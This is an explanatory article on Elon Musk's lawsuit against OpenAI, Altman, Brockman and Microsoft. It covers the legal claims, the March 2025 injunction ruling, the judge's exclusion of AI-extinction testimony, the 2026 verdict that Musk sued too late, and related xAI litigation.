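# Musk v. OpenAI and the risks of a commercial rival arguing for AI safety in court

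## The lawsuit, the parties and the legal terms

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned from a charity into a company. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He accused them of taking his donations for a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence safely and for the public's benefit, then running it for private profit. He lost in May 2026. Some former OpenAI employees with no stake in xAI had also complained that the company was abandoning its nonprofit mission, and it is unclear whether having Musk argue their cause helped or hurt it.

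### From nonprofit to company

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI in December 2015. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would outdo people at most intellectual work, and they agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling that sets out the undisputed history, quotes both phrases from the founders' own papers. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised that its technology would benefit the public and would be open source (free for anyone to inspect and reuse) "when applicable", and said it was not organized for "the private gain of any person".

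Musk was one of the largest early donors. He gave $5 million a quarter for a time in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million towards office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) referred to "undisputed $44+ million donations", and two months later Musk's lawyers were still claiming a loss of $44 million. A later court order put the total at about $38 million, the figure used at trial. Neither order explains the difference of about $6 million. The higher figure dates from before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, while the lower one is based on exhibits and depositions, so $44 million is probably what Musk first alleged and $38 million what the evidence later supported.

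By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a profit-making company alongside the charity. Musk preferred to tie OpenAI to Tesla, his electric-car company, as its "cash cow". On 20 September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But in November Brockman wrote in his personal files that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit form three months later "then it was a lie".

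Those notes became some of Musk's best evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave jurors another account of the same months. He said that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, had wanted to hold more than half of it, and had stopped his quarterly payments in the middle of the talks.

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying its rent. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn returns up to a fixed cap. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement a few days before it went out. Musk answered neither, but on the day of the announcement he asked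 Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. There is no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019, another $2 billion in March 2021, and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Musk, he understood what had happened when the last of these deals was made.

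Musk started xAI in March 2023. It began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. His lawyers described xAI in court as a way to honor his commitment to open-source AI. By March 2025 it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from investors who had also backed OpenAI. It has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in an October 2025 restructuring.

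### Two lawsuits and one trial

Musk first sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 29 February 2024. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new case in federal court against Altman, Brockman and a group of OpenAI entities. In November he expanded it to 26 claims and added plaintiffs and defendants. xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, joined him as a plaintiff. So did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who is a director of Musk's company Neuralink and has children with him.

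Microsoft was the most important of the new defendants. Musk accused it of aiding and abetting, which here means knowingly giving substantial help to people breaching a duty. He also named two individuals with ties to Microsoft and OpenAI's board, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was a defendant because Musk had wanted him as a fellow plaintiff and had received no answer. Fortune (2026) reported on the eve of the trial that OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft all denied wrongdoing. OpenAI also brought a counterclaim against Musk.

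The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, an Obama appointee according to Courthouse News. She set an early trial for the claims about OpenAI's charitable origins because she saw a public interest in deciding them quickly. She postponed OpenAI's counterclaims and the antitrust claims, in which Musk and xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of restraining competition.

In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available only when the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. On 24 April she let Musk drop two fraud claims, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). Three claims remained for the jury: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense), and the aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft.

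Musk asked the defendants to surrender gains that Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* puts at $134 billion. Fortune (2026) puts his demand at $150 billion. By the time of the trial, he was asking for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable side rather than to himself. He also wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board.

The trial opened with jury selection in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk took the stand the next day and told jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". More than twenty witnesses testified over eleven days. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Eight days after the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts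 remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims.

### What the legal terms mean

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose the donor gave them for. Under California law, a trust exists only if the donor meant to create one, there is property for it to cover, and its charitable purpose is reasonably specific. Someone who gives a hospital money for whatever it needs has made an ordinary gift, while someone who gives it money to support medical research has created a trust.

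Musk had no signed agreement with OpenAI. He relied on emails and on two terms he said he had attached to his money: OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and it would be open source. Neither term concerned safety. OpenAI answered that he had made an ordinary gift, to be spent on its general mission. A year before the trial, Fortune (2025) said the whole case would depend on whether his money came with conditions. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers held that the evidence conflicted and that the question needed a trial.

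A state's attorney general normally enforces such a duty. A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors misuse the money, as a business's shareholders can, and the people it exists to serve may be the public at large, so the law gives the task to an official who acts for the public. This also protects charities from what California's supreme court called "harassing litigation" by outsiders who dislike how they are run.

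Until 1964, only California's attorney general could bring such a case. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the court allowed others with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, to sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. Musk asked Bonta for relator status, meaning permission to bring a claim that otherwise belongs to the attorney general. Bonta had not replied by March 2025, and in April he declined to join the lawsuit.

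The remaining issue was standing, the right to bring a particular claim, which usually requires a personal legal stake in it. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing because he "did not make the cash donations" himself. He had paid first through YC.org, which received money for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. These accounts take legal ownership of the money at once, give the donor an immediate tax deduction, and let the donor recommend where the money goes.

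Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument. Musk had recommended that the funds give to OpenAI, and they had done so. She thought a stricter rule would make many charitable gifts unenforceable. Some older authority supported OpenAI on the broader question of whether donors may sue at all. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that California courts draw on, expressly barred donors from suing. She followed the 2012 edition, which allows them to sue.

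A plaintiff must show standing for each claim, and Musk lacked it for some. For example, he could not sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because he was no longer a member, director or officer of the organization and did not have the attorney general's permission.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a party from acting while the case is still undecided. Musk asked for one in November 2024 to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. To get it, he had to show that he would probably win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, that the balance of hardship favored him, and that the order would serve the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request in March 2025 because he had not met the first condition. It called his chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up", which is not enough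 for such a drastic order. Judge Gonzalez Rogers added that if there was a trust, Musk would meet the other three conditions.

The "toss-up" was a forecast about the merits, meaning the substance of a claim. The merits here were whether Musk's gifts created a trust and whether OpenAI breached it. A plaintiff can be right on the merits and still lose on a procedural question such as timing or standing.

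One common way to lose like that is to miss the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. In California the deadline is three years for fraud and two for the kind of unjust enrichment that Musk alleged. The period can start on the day of the wrong or later, when the plaintiff discovers it or has reason to discover it, so a dispute about a deadline can easily become a dispute about what the plaintiff knew and when.

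Musk filed in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged fraud before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and to the drafts that Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he understood its extent only with the $10 billion Microsoft deal of 2023. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers thought that the evidence could support either account. The fraud claim was no longer part of the case by the time of the trial, but the dispute over dates also applied to the remaining claims.

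The nine jurors formed an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge may adopt or reject. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict as soon as the clerk had read it.

An amicus brief is a written argument that someone who is not a party to a case offers to the court. Those who file one are called amici. A group of former OpenAI employees tried to file one in April 2025. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) turned them down because their draft made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions before her.

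### Three risks

Musk was a rival plaintiff, a party that sues its commercial competitor. His case could harm the cause of AI safety in three ways. Most obviously, listeners may take a warning about OpenAI's conduct for a self-interested move in a business fight. Savitt presented it that way when he told the jury that it was too late "to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). Former employees, nonprofits or scholars who share the concern for their own reasons may also come to look like Musk's allies. Finally, people may misread the loss as a verdict on safety, although the jury, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out, never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

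## Why the court never had to decide whether AI is dangerous

Musk wrote at length about the danger of AI in both complaints he filed in 2024, but he sued over broken promises and misused donations. A jury could decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise without deciding how dangerous AI is.

### What Musk alleged about safety

In the *Complaint* that opened the state case in February, Musk (2024) called AGI "perhaps the greatest existential threat we face today". He said he had warned Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2013 that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct, and that Page had accused him of favoring his own species over intelligent machines. He also quoted Altman, who had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk did not accuse Altman of having disagreed with him about the danger.

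Musk accused OpenAI of breaking what he called the "Founding Agreement", under which it would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity and would be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Under this wording, safety was a reason to keep technology secret. Musk alleged that OpenAI had hidden the design of GPT-4, its most powerful model when it came out in March 2023, for commercial reasons rather than for safety. He praised the company for releasing an earlier model, GPT-2, in full, even though people could adapt it for misuse.

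A court can enforce a promise to publish without deciding whether publishing is wise. A demand for publication fits oddly with a warning about extinction, because someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous might want fewer people to have it. Musk answered that concentrated control is the greater danger, and he believed AGI would be especially harmful in the hands of a closed, for-profit company like Google. If he was right, nonprofit ownership and openness were themselves safety measures, though many people who worry about AI would dispute that.

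Musk's state complaint argued that GPT-4 was already AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. In September 2020 OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft, but only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Musk did not trust the board to make that decision. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he had returned within days, and most of the directors had then left. Musk alleged that Altman had handpicked their replacements with Microsoft's blessing. He therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, and to make the same ruling about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system that Reuters had reported on.

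Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was thin. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and it had got 77% on an exam for sommeliers. Microsoft's researchers had written that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying it was AGI. Musk himself mentioned that GPT-4 still produced its output a piece at a time and could not backtrack. Even if a judge had agreed with him, the ruling would have been about what GPT-4 could do and what Microsoft had licensed. It would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous, because a system that matches people at most tasks could be harmless and a much less capable one could be dangerous. The AGI claim was the closest Musk came to asking a court for a finding about AI itself, and it never reached the jury.

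The state complaint made five claims: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (which protects people who rely on a promise even without a full contract), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair business practices, and a demand for an accounting of the money. Musk did not allege in any of them that an OpenAI product had injured anyone.

When Musk moved to federal court, he made the case about fraud. In the August *Complaint*, Musk (2024) accused Altman of "preying on Musk's humanitarian concern" about AI. He said Altman and Brockman had won him over by promising "a safer, more open course than profit-driven tech giants", and called the promise "the hook for Altman's long con". The danger of AI matters even less in this version. Selling fake flood insurance is fraud even if the buyer's house stands on a hill. Similarly, Musk could try to prove that Altman had exploited his fear of AI whether or not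 the fear was justified.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

The first real test of these claims was a request by Musk, Zilis and xAI for a preliminary injunction. At the hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said it was a "stretch" for Musk to claim irreparable harm, and she called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires". Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*, reported that she also wondered why anyone would hand over so much money "on a handshake". But she thought his account was plausible and said a jury would hear him testify.

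A month later she denied all four of the plaintiffs' requests. Three of them had little to do with OpenAI's charitable origins:

- Musk and xAI wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors from funding competitors. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had no standing here, because any harm would have fallen on xAI. For its part, xAI relied mainly on three news articles, had no statement from an investor who would confirm the story, and had raised billions anyway. Altman denied under oath that he had imposed such a condition.
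- They wanted to prevent Microsoft and OpenAI from sharing board members. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023 and Templeton had given up her observer's seat in July 2024, both before Musk raised the issue in court, so the plaintiffs had no current injury to complain of and no standing.
- Musk and Zilis wanted to block deals between OpenAI and businesses in which its directors had a financial interest. They lacked standing for that as well.

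The remaining request was to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. Lack of standing had defeated much of the motion, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Musk's standing as a donor for this request. The request failed because the evidence that a trust existed was not strong enough. In one of the emails he relied on, from April 2016, Musk wrote that it was wise to approach AI with caution and to keep its power out of the hands of any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The judge found the emails "highly suggestive", but she also had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and she called his chances a toss-up. She read the 2016 email for what it showed about the terms of his gifts, and did not need to decide whether he was right about AI.

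Federal courts in California use a "sliding scale", under which a plaintiff whose chance of winning is a toss-up can still get an injunction if he raises serious questions and the balance of hardship tips sharply his way. The scale did not help Musk. Gonzalez Rogers commented favorably on his case for the other conditions, but held that they were "derivative of, and dependent on" the existence of a trust. If Musk had made an ordinary gift, there was no trust for OpenAI to breach, and so no breach that could harm the public. On that view, a strong public interest could not make up for weak proof of a trust.

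Her account of the harm was about money. Musk's lawyers had complained that OpenAI used tax-subsidized donations to develop technology and then moved it into for-profit companies. She asked whether the point was that people should not take a tax deduction for giving to a nonprofit which then puts the money into a for-profit enterprise. The lawyers agreed, and she accepted that this would be "significant and irreparable harm". This is consistent with her calling the claim a "stretch" at the hearing, where she had doubted that Musk himself would be harmed. The harm she recognized in the order was to the public, whose taxes had subsidized the gifts. (She added that an offer of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which Musk and other buyers had made the week after the hearing, undermined his claim of irreparable harm.)

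Gonzalez Rogers also relied on OpenAI's founding papers to identify the public interest. She thought an injunction would serve the public if a conversion endangered the purposes set out in those papers, and she could have reasoned in much the same way about a hospital or a museum.

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, read the order as a sign that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) reported his view under a headline that was stronger than his comments. Musk's win was the early trial. Gonzalez Rogers did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, and she hurried because of the potential for harm "if a conversion contrary to law occurred", which again is a concern about legality.

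### The claims that survived, and what Musk had to prove

On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers decided which of the early-trial claims were strong enough to continue. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they would add up to a legal wrong. Seven claims survived at least in part. Three were the ones that eventually went to the jury: charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting. For the rest, Musk had to prove the following:

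- **Implied contract.** He had to show that the parties' conduct amounted to an agreement, that he had kept his side of it, and that OpenAI had broken it at his expense.
- **Fraud.** This required a false statement or promise, knowledge that it was false, an intention to make Musk rely on it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss.
- **Constructive fraud.** Here a breach of a special duty towards Musk, such as a trustee's, could take the place of a deliberate lie.
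- **Interference with a contract, against Microsoft.** Musk had to show that Microsoft knew of his contract with OpenAI and had deliberately acted to disrupt it.

Two of the claims Gonzalez Rogers dismissed came closer to wider complaints about OpenAI. Musk alleged false advertising, citing OpenAI's public promise in 2015 to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That claim failed because he had helped write the statement and so could hardly say it had misled him. He also alleged racketeering under a federal law against organized wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers held that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not racketeering acts. She let Musk try to fix that claim, but it played no part in the trial.

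The list of claims shrank over the following year. In October 2025 Musk had to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers threw out the interference claim and the separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) noted that Musk could still seek that recovery as a remedy for aiding and abetting. He dropped the two fraud claims in April, leaving three for the jury.

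The table sets some of the things a critic of OpenAI might want a court to say beside the questions that these claims raised.

| Statement about safety | Legal question in the case |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's products are unsafe. | Was a charitable trust formed and breached? |
| Advanced AI could kill everyone. | Did Musk give his money on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source? |
| OpenAI puts profit ahead of caution. | Did OpenAI, Altman or Brockman unfairly keep a benefit at Musk's expense? |
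| Microsoft is speeding up a dangerous race. | Did Microsoft know of a breach of duty and substantially help with it? |
| OpenAI is putting people at risk now. | Did Musk sue before the deadline? |

It is possible to believe every statement on the left and still answer "no" to every question on the right, or the reverse.

The jury could have found for Musk even if it thought AI was not dangerous. It would have found that he gave money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. It could then have found a breach in the 2019 transfer of nearly all of OpenAI's staff and intellectual property to the for-profit arm, or in that year's deal with Microsoft. The deal gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source. To show what Microsoft knew, Musk had a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief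 technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's donors realized that it might "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this evidence in its summary judgment ruling. All of it concerns ownership, licensing and what Microsoft knew.

Musk could have lost even if everyone in the courtroom believed that AI might end humanity. Jurors might have decided that he had made an ordinary gift or that OpenAI had kept to its terms. They decided the case on a third ground, that he had waited too long to sue.

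Courts can ordinarily decide whether the terms of a gift were kept without judging the problem the gift was meant to address. In a California case from 2005, a foundation had given UCLA money for a professorship in heart and lung surgery, on the condition that it support basic research. The foundation sued, alleging that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified, and the court allowed the suit. A judge could decide whether UCLA had kept to the terms without forming any view about the dangers of heart disease.

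Musk might have brought safety closer to the center of the trial if he had donated on the condition that OpenAI take some safety measure, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But he claimed no such condition, and even that one would have required the jury to decide only whether OpenAI had done the tests, not whether AI threatens humanity.

### What Musk asked the court to do

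The same gap shows in the remedies. In the state case Musk asked for an order that OpenAI keep making its research and technology public, and another that it stop using its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else in particular. He promised to give any damages to charity. In the federal case, Fortune (2024) reported, he wanted three times the $44.6 million he said he had donated, as well as the release of OpenAI's research. (Federal racketeering law allows triple damages.)

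By early 2026 the sums were much larger. C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist Musk had hired as an expert, estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft owed Musk between $79 billion and $134 billion. He reasoned that Musk had provided seed money and so deserved a share of what OpenAI was now worth. The companies' lawyers objected that this would give a donor who had become a competitor as much as 2,900 times what he had put in. At a hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would let Wazzan testify, but said she found the analysis "not particularly persuasive". Bloomberg Government's report on the hearing, *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026), added that any figure from the jury would probably be advisory and that she was unlikely to allow punitive damages.

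In April 2026, Musk asked that the money go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which was close to what he had offered in the state case. This answered the companies' complaint about enriching a competitor but did not strengthen the reasoning behind the estimate. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reported that he also wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure. He wanted Altman off the board as well.

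None of these orders would have set a safety standard for OpenAI's models. Any safety benefit would have come indirectly, from a change in who ran OpenAI. In the state complaint, Musk argued that directors with no financial stake in OpenAI would put humanity ahead of financial success, and that OpenAI lost this safeguard when Altman returned in 2023. This is a reasonable argument for nonprofit control, since a board that doesn't profit from a release has less reason to rush it. But it depends on how the new directors would behave, and the judge could not have ordered them to be careful. The demand for openness might even have reduced safety if it had given more people access to a dangerous model.

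### Limits on testimony about risk

At the 13 March hearing, Gonzalez Rogers also refused to let OpenAI ask Musk about his alleged use of ketamine, an anesthetic that can cause hallucinations, during important negotiations. She considered the questions irrelevant without better evidence of how the drug affects the mind. She allowed limited questions about his visits to the Burning Man festival because OpenAI said he was there during significant communications with the company.

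The argument about AI risk peaked on 30 April, the third day of Musk's testimony, before the jury entered the courtroom. The discussion included "The Terminator" movies, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's side was about to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's written report referred to catastrophic scenarios, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the judge to exclude those scenarios.

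Musk's lawyer Steve Molo protested that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep the jury from understanding risks that scientists accept. "We all could die because of AI," he said. Gonzalez Rogers replied that he might believe that. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that she barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe because, in her words, "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

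The judge also found it ironic that, despite the risks Molo described, Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". She suspected that plenty of people did not want "to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", but said that it didn't matter because the trial would not go into those issues. The jury was absent, so none of this was evidence, but her remarks suggest one practical reason for the ruling. If Russell had told jurors that AI could cause human extinction, OpenAI would have had a good argument for asking whether Musk's own AI company made extinction less likely, and the trial could have become a dispute over which side was safer.

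The judge told Molo that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". Federal judges have to screen expert testimony for reliability as well as relevance, so she may have thought the extinction scenarios too speculative for an expert to present as science. Or she may have meant only the risks she had already decided to allow. Her main reason for limiting his testimony was that the subject lay outside the case, and she said herself that there were risks, so the ruling was not a finding that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

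Russell testified on 4 May. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* put his fee at $5,000 an hour. He told jurors about racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachment to the software had led them into psychosis. AIChief reported that he also spoke about cybersecurity and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

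Russell's testimony came closest to Musk's case when he discussed competition. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and that its lead would grow. If competitors believe this, each has a reason to hurry, even when all of them would be safer going slowly. Russell described the result as a tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety.

Russell's warning was about the whole industry and applied to xAI as much as to OpenAI. He was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies or examine its corporate documents in detail. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that Musk's lawyers still had to connect the dangers of the race to particular decisions that a court could treat as a breach.

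Evidence of that kind had to come from OpenAI's records and from people who had worked there or sat on its board. In his state complaint, Musk cited the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and news reports of a rift over safety. He said that the director Helen Toner believed keeping Altman out would serve OpenAI's mission by putting humanity's safety above profit. Even if she did believe this and was right, it would not have been enough, because directors can disagree about whether their chief executive is careful enough without anyone having breached a charitable trust. Musk would still have had to show that the dispute involved one of the terms on which he gave his money. For the defense, Brockman told the jury that OpenAI's mission had always been his first goal and that Musk had been the one who wanted sole control.

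### Should the jury have heard more?

The first argument for keeping extinction out of the trial is that it was irrelevant. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the outcome more or less likely, and the probability that AI will kill everyone has no bearing on what Musk and Altman agreed in 2015. Judges may also exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will prejudice jurors, confuse them or waste their time. Extinction is more likely to do so than most subjects. A juror who came to see OpenAI as a threat to their children might want to stop it regardless of what was in the emails. The ketamine ruling suggests the judge was even-handed, because it kept out sensational material that would have hurt Musk.

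The argument against exclusion is that safety was part of the mission OpenAI had allegedly betrayed. The founders had agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement". According to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers argued at trial that OpenAI began as a charity focused on AI safety and lost its way pursuing money. Jurors who did not understand the fear of AI might not understand why anyone would insist on a nonprofit, or why a rich donor would attach terms to his gifts. Molo added that OpenAI presents itself as a company trying to prevent these same risks.

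Separating what the founders believed from whether they were right answers much of this objection. Their fear of AI in 2015 is a historical fact, and it helps to explain what they wanted from OpenAI. The founders could testify to it themselves, and Musk did. He told jurors that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone", and that this was why he had wanted an open-source charity. Russell was not a founder, and his opinion on extinction would mostly have helped to show that the fear was justified, which Musk did not need to prove.

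This distinction does not fully explain what the jury heard. If Russell's views on extinction were irrelevant because the trial was not about the dangers of AI, then so were his views on discrimination, job losses and psychosis, which had less to do with the reasons for founding OpenAI. Jurors therefore heard an expert discuss many of the risks of AI, but not the one that Musk said had moved him to act. OpenAI's lawyer could still use safety to attack Musk, and confronted him with having called the company's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Musk's side could fairly complain that this was lopsided. Limiting Russell to the race between AI companies would have been more consistent, because the race at least bore on why the founders had wanted a nonprofit.

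A different ruling probably would not have changed the verdict. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and testimony from Russell about extinction would not have helped it decide when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing.

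## How OpenAI used Musk's rival company against the safety claim

OpenAI never had to argue that AI was safe. Its lawyers argued that safety was not Musk's real reason for suing. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, William Savitt left Musk's fears about AGI alone in cross-examination and tried to show that he cared about profiting from it at least as much as OpenAI's team did. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

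1. Musk owns a company that competes with OpenAI.
2. He once wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself, as long as he controlled it.
3. His own company is no more careful about safety than OpenAI is.
4. Therefore his talk of safety is a pretext for hurting a competitor.

OpenAI had strong evidence for the first two claims and weaker evidence for the third, its comparison of safety records. The conclusion would not follow even if all three were true.

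### A competitor in the making

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 but did not announce it until 12 July. In its April 2025 counterclaims against him and xAI, OpenAI (2025) described what he did between those dates, and some of it looks different once one knows that he was building a competitor.

For example, Musk backed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. xAI had no such model, so a pause would have done it little harm and given it time to catch up. At trial Savitt asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, as Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage. In that account Musk signed shortly before incorporating xAI, while OpenAI says he backed the pause a few days after. His reply doesn't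 explain why he kept his plans private. But he had a good point about the other signatures, because hundreds of people wanted a pause for reasons that had nothing to do with xAI.

A few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer asked to see OpenAI's confidential documents. The lawyer said that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to be sure that Microsoft was not taking advantage of OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer allegedly warned that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". A large donor might reasonably ask such questions, but OpenAI complains that it did not know it was dealing with a competitor.

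On the stand, Musk played down the rivalry, saying that xAI had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. This defense is weak, because a company far behind has more to gain from a court order that slows the leader. It is also hard to reconcile with his own lawsuit, in which he and xAI had accused OpenAI of discouraging investors from funding its competitors.

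Savitt then asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own models to mimic them. Musk said that AI companies generally did this. Savitt took that as a yes, and Musk answered, "Partly." WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* rightly includes the word "seemingly", since Musk did not say which models xAI had used or how much. The answer had no bearing on whether OpenAI was safe, but it was embarrassing for Musk, whose company was accusing OpenAI in another court of stealing its secrets.

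### The other lawsuits

xAI had filed that other case in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had poached its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. OpenAI responded with the argument from motive. "Unable to match OpenAI's innovation," its lawyers wrote, xAI had brought a groundless case (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Musk’s xAI Filed Secrets Suit to ‘Bully’ Ex-Workers* (2025) quotes the filing).

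Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. On 15 June she dismissed it with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal information about xAI's chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed it. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that this was Musk's second loss to OpenAI in four weeks. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal expenses, arguing that the lawsuit "should never have been filed".

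The remaining case is in Texas, where Musk's social network X and his AI company accused OpenAI and Apple in 2025 of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots through a deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused OpenAI's request to see them because they were not relevant to the claims against OpenAI. A jury in Fort Worth will hear those claims in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), which cites Reuters.

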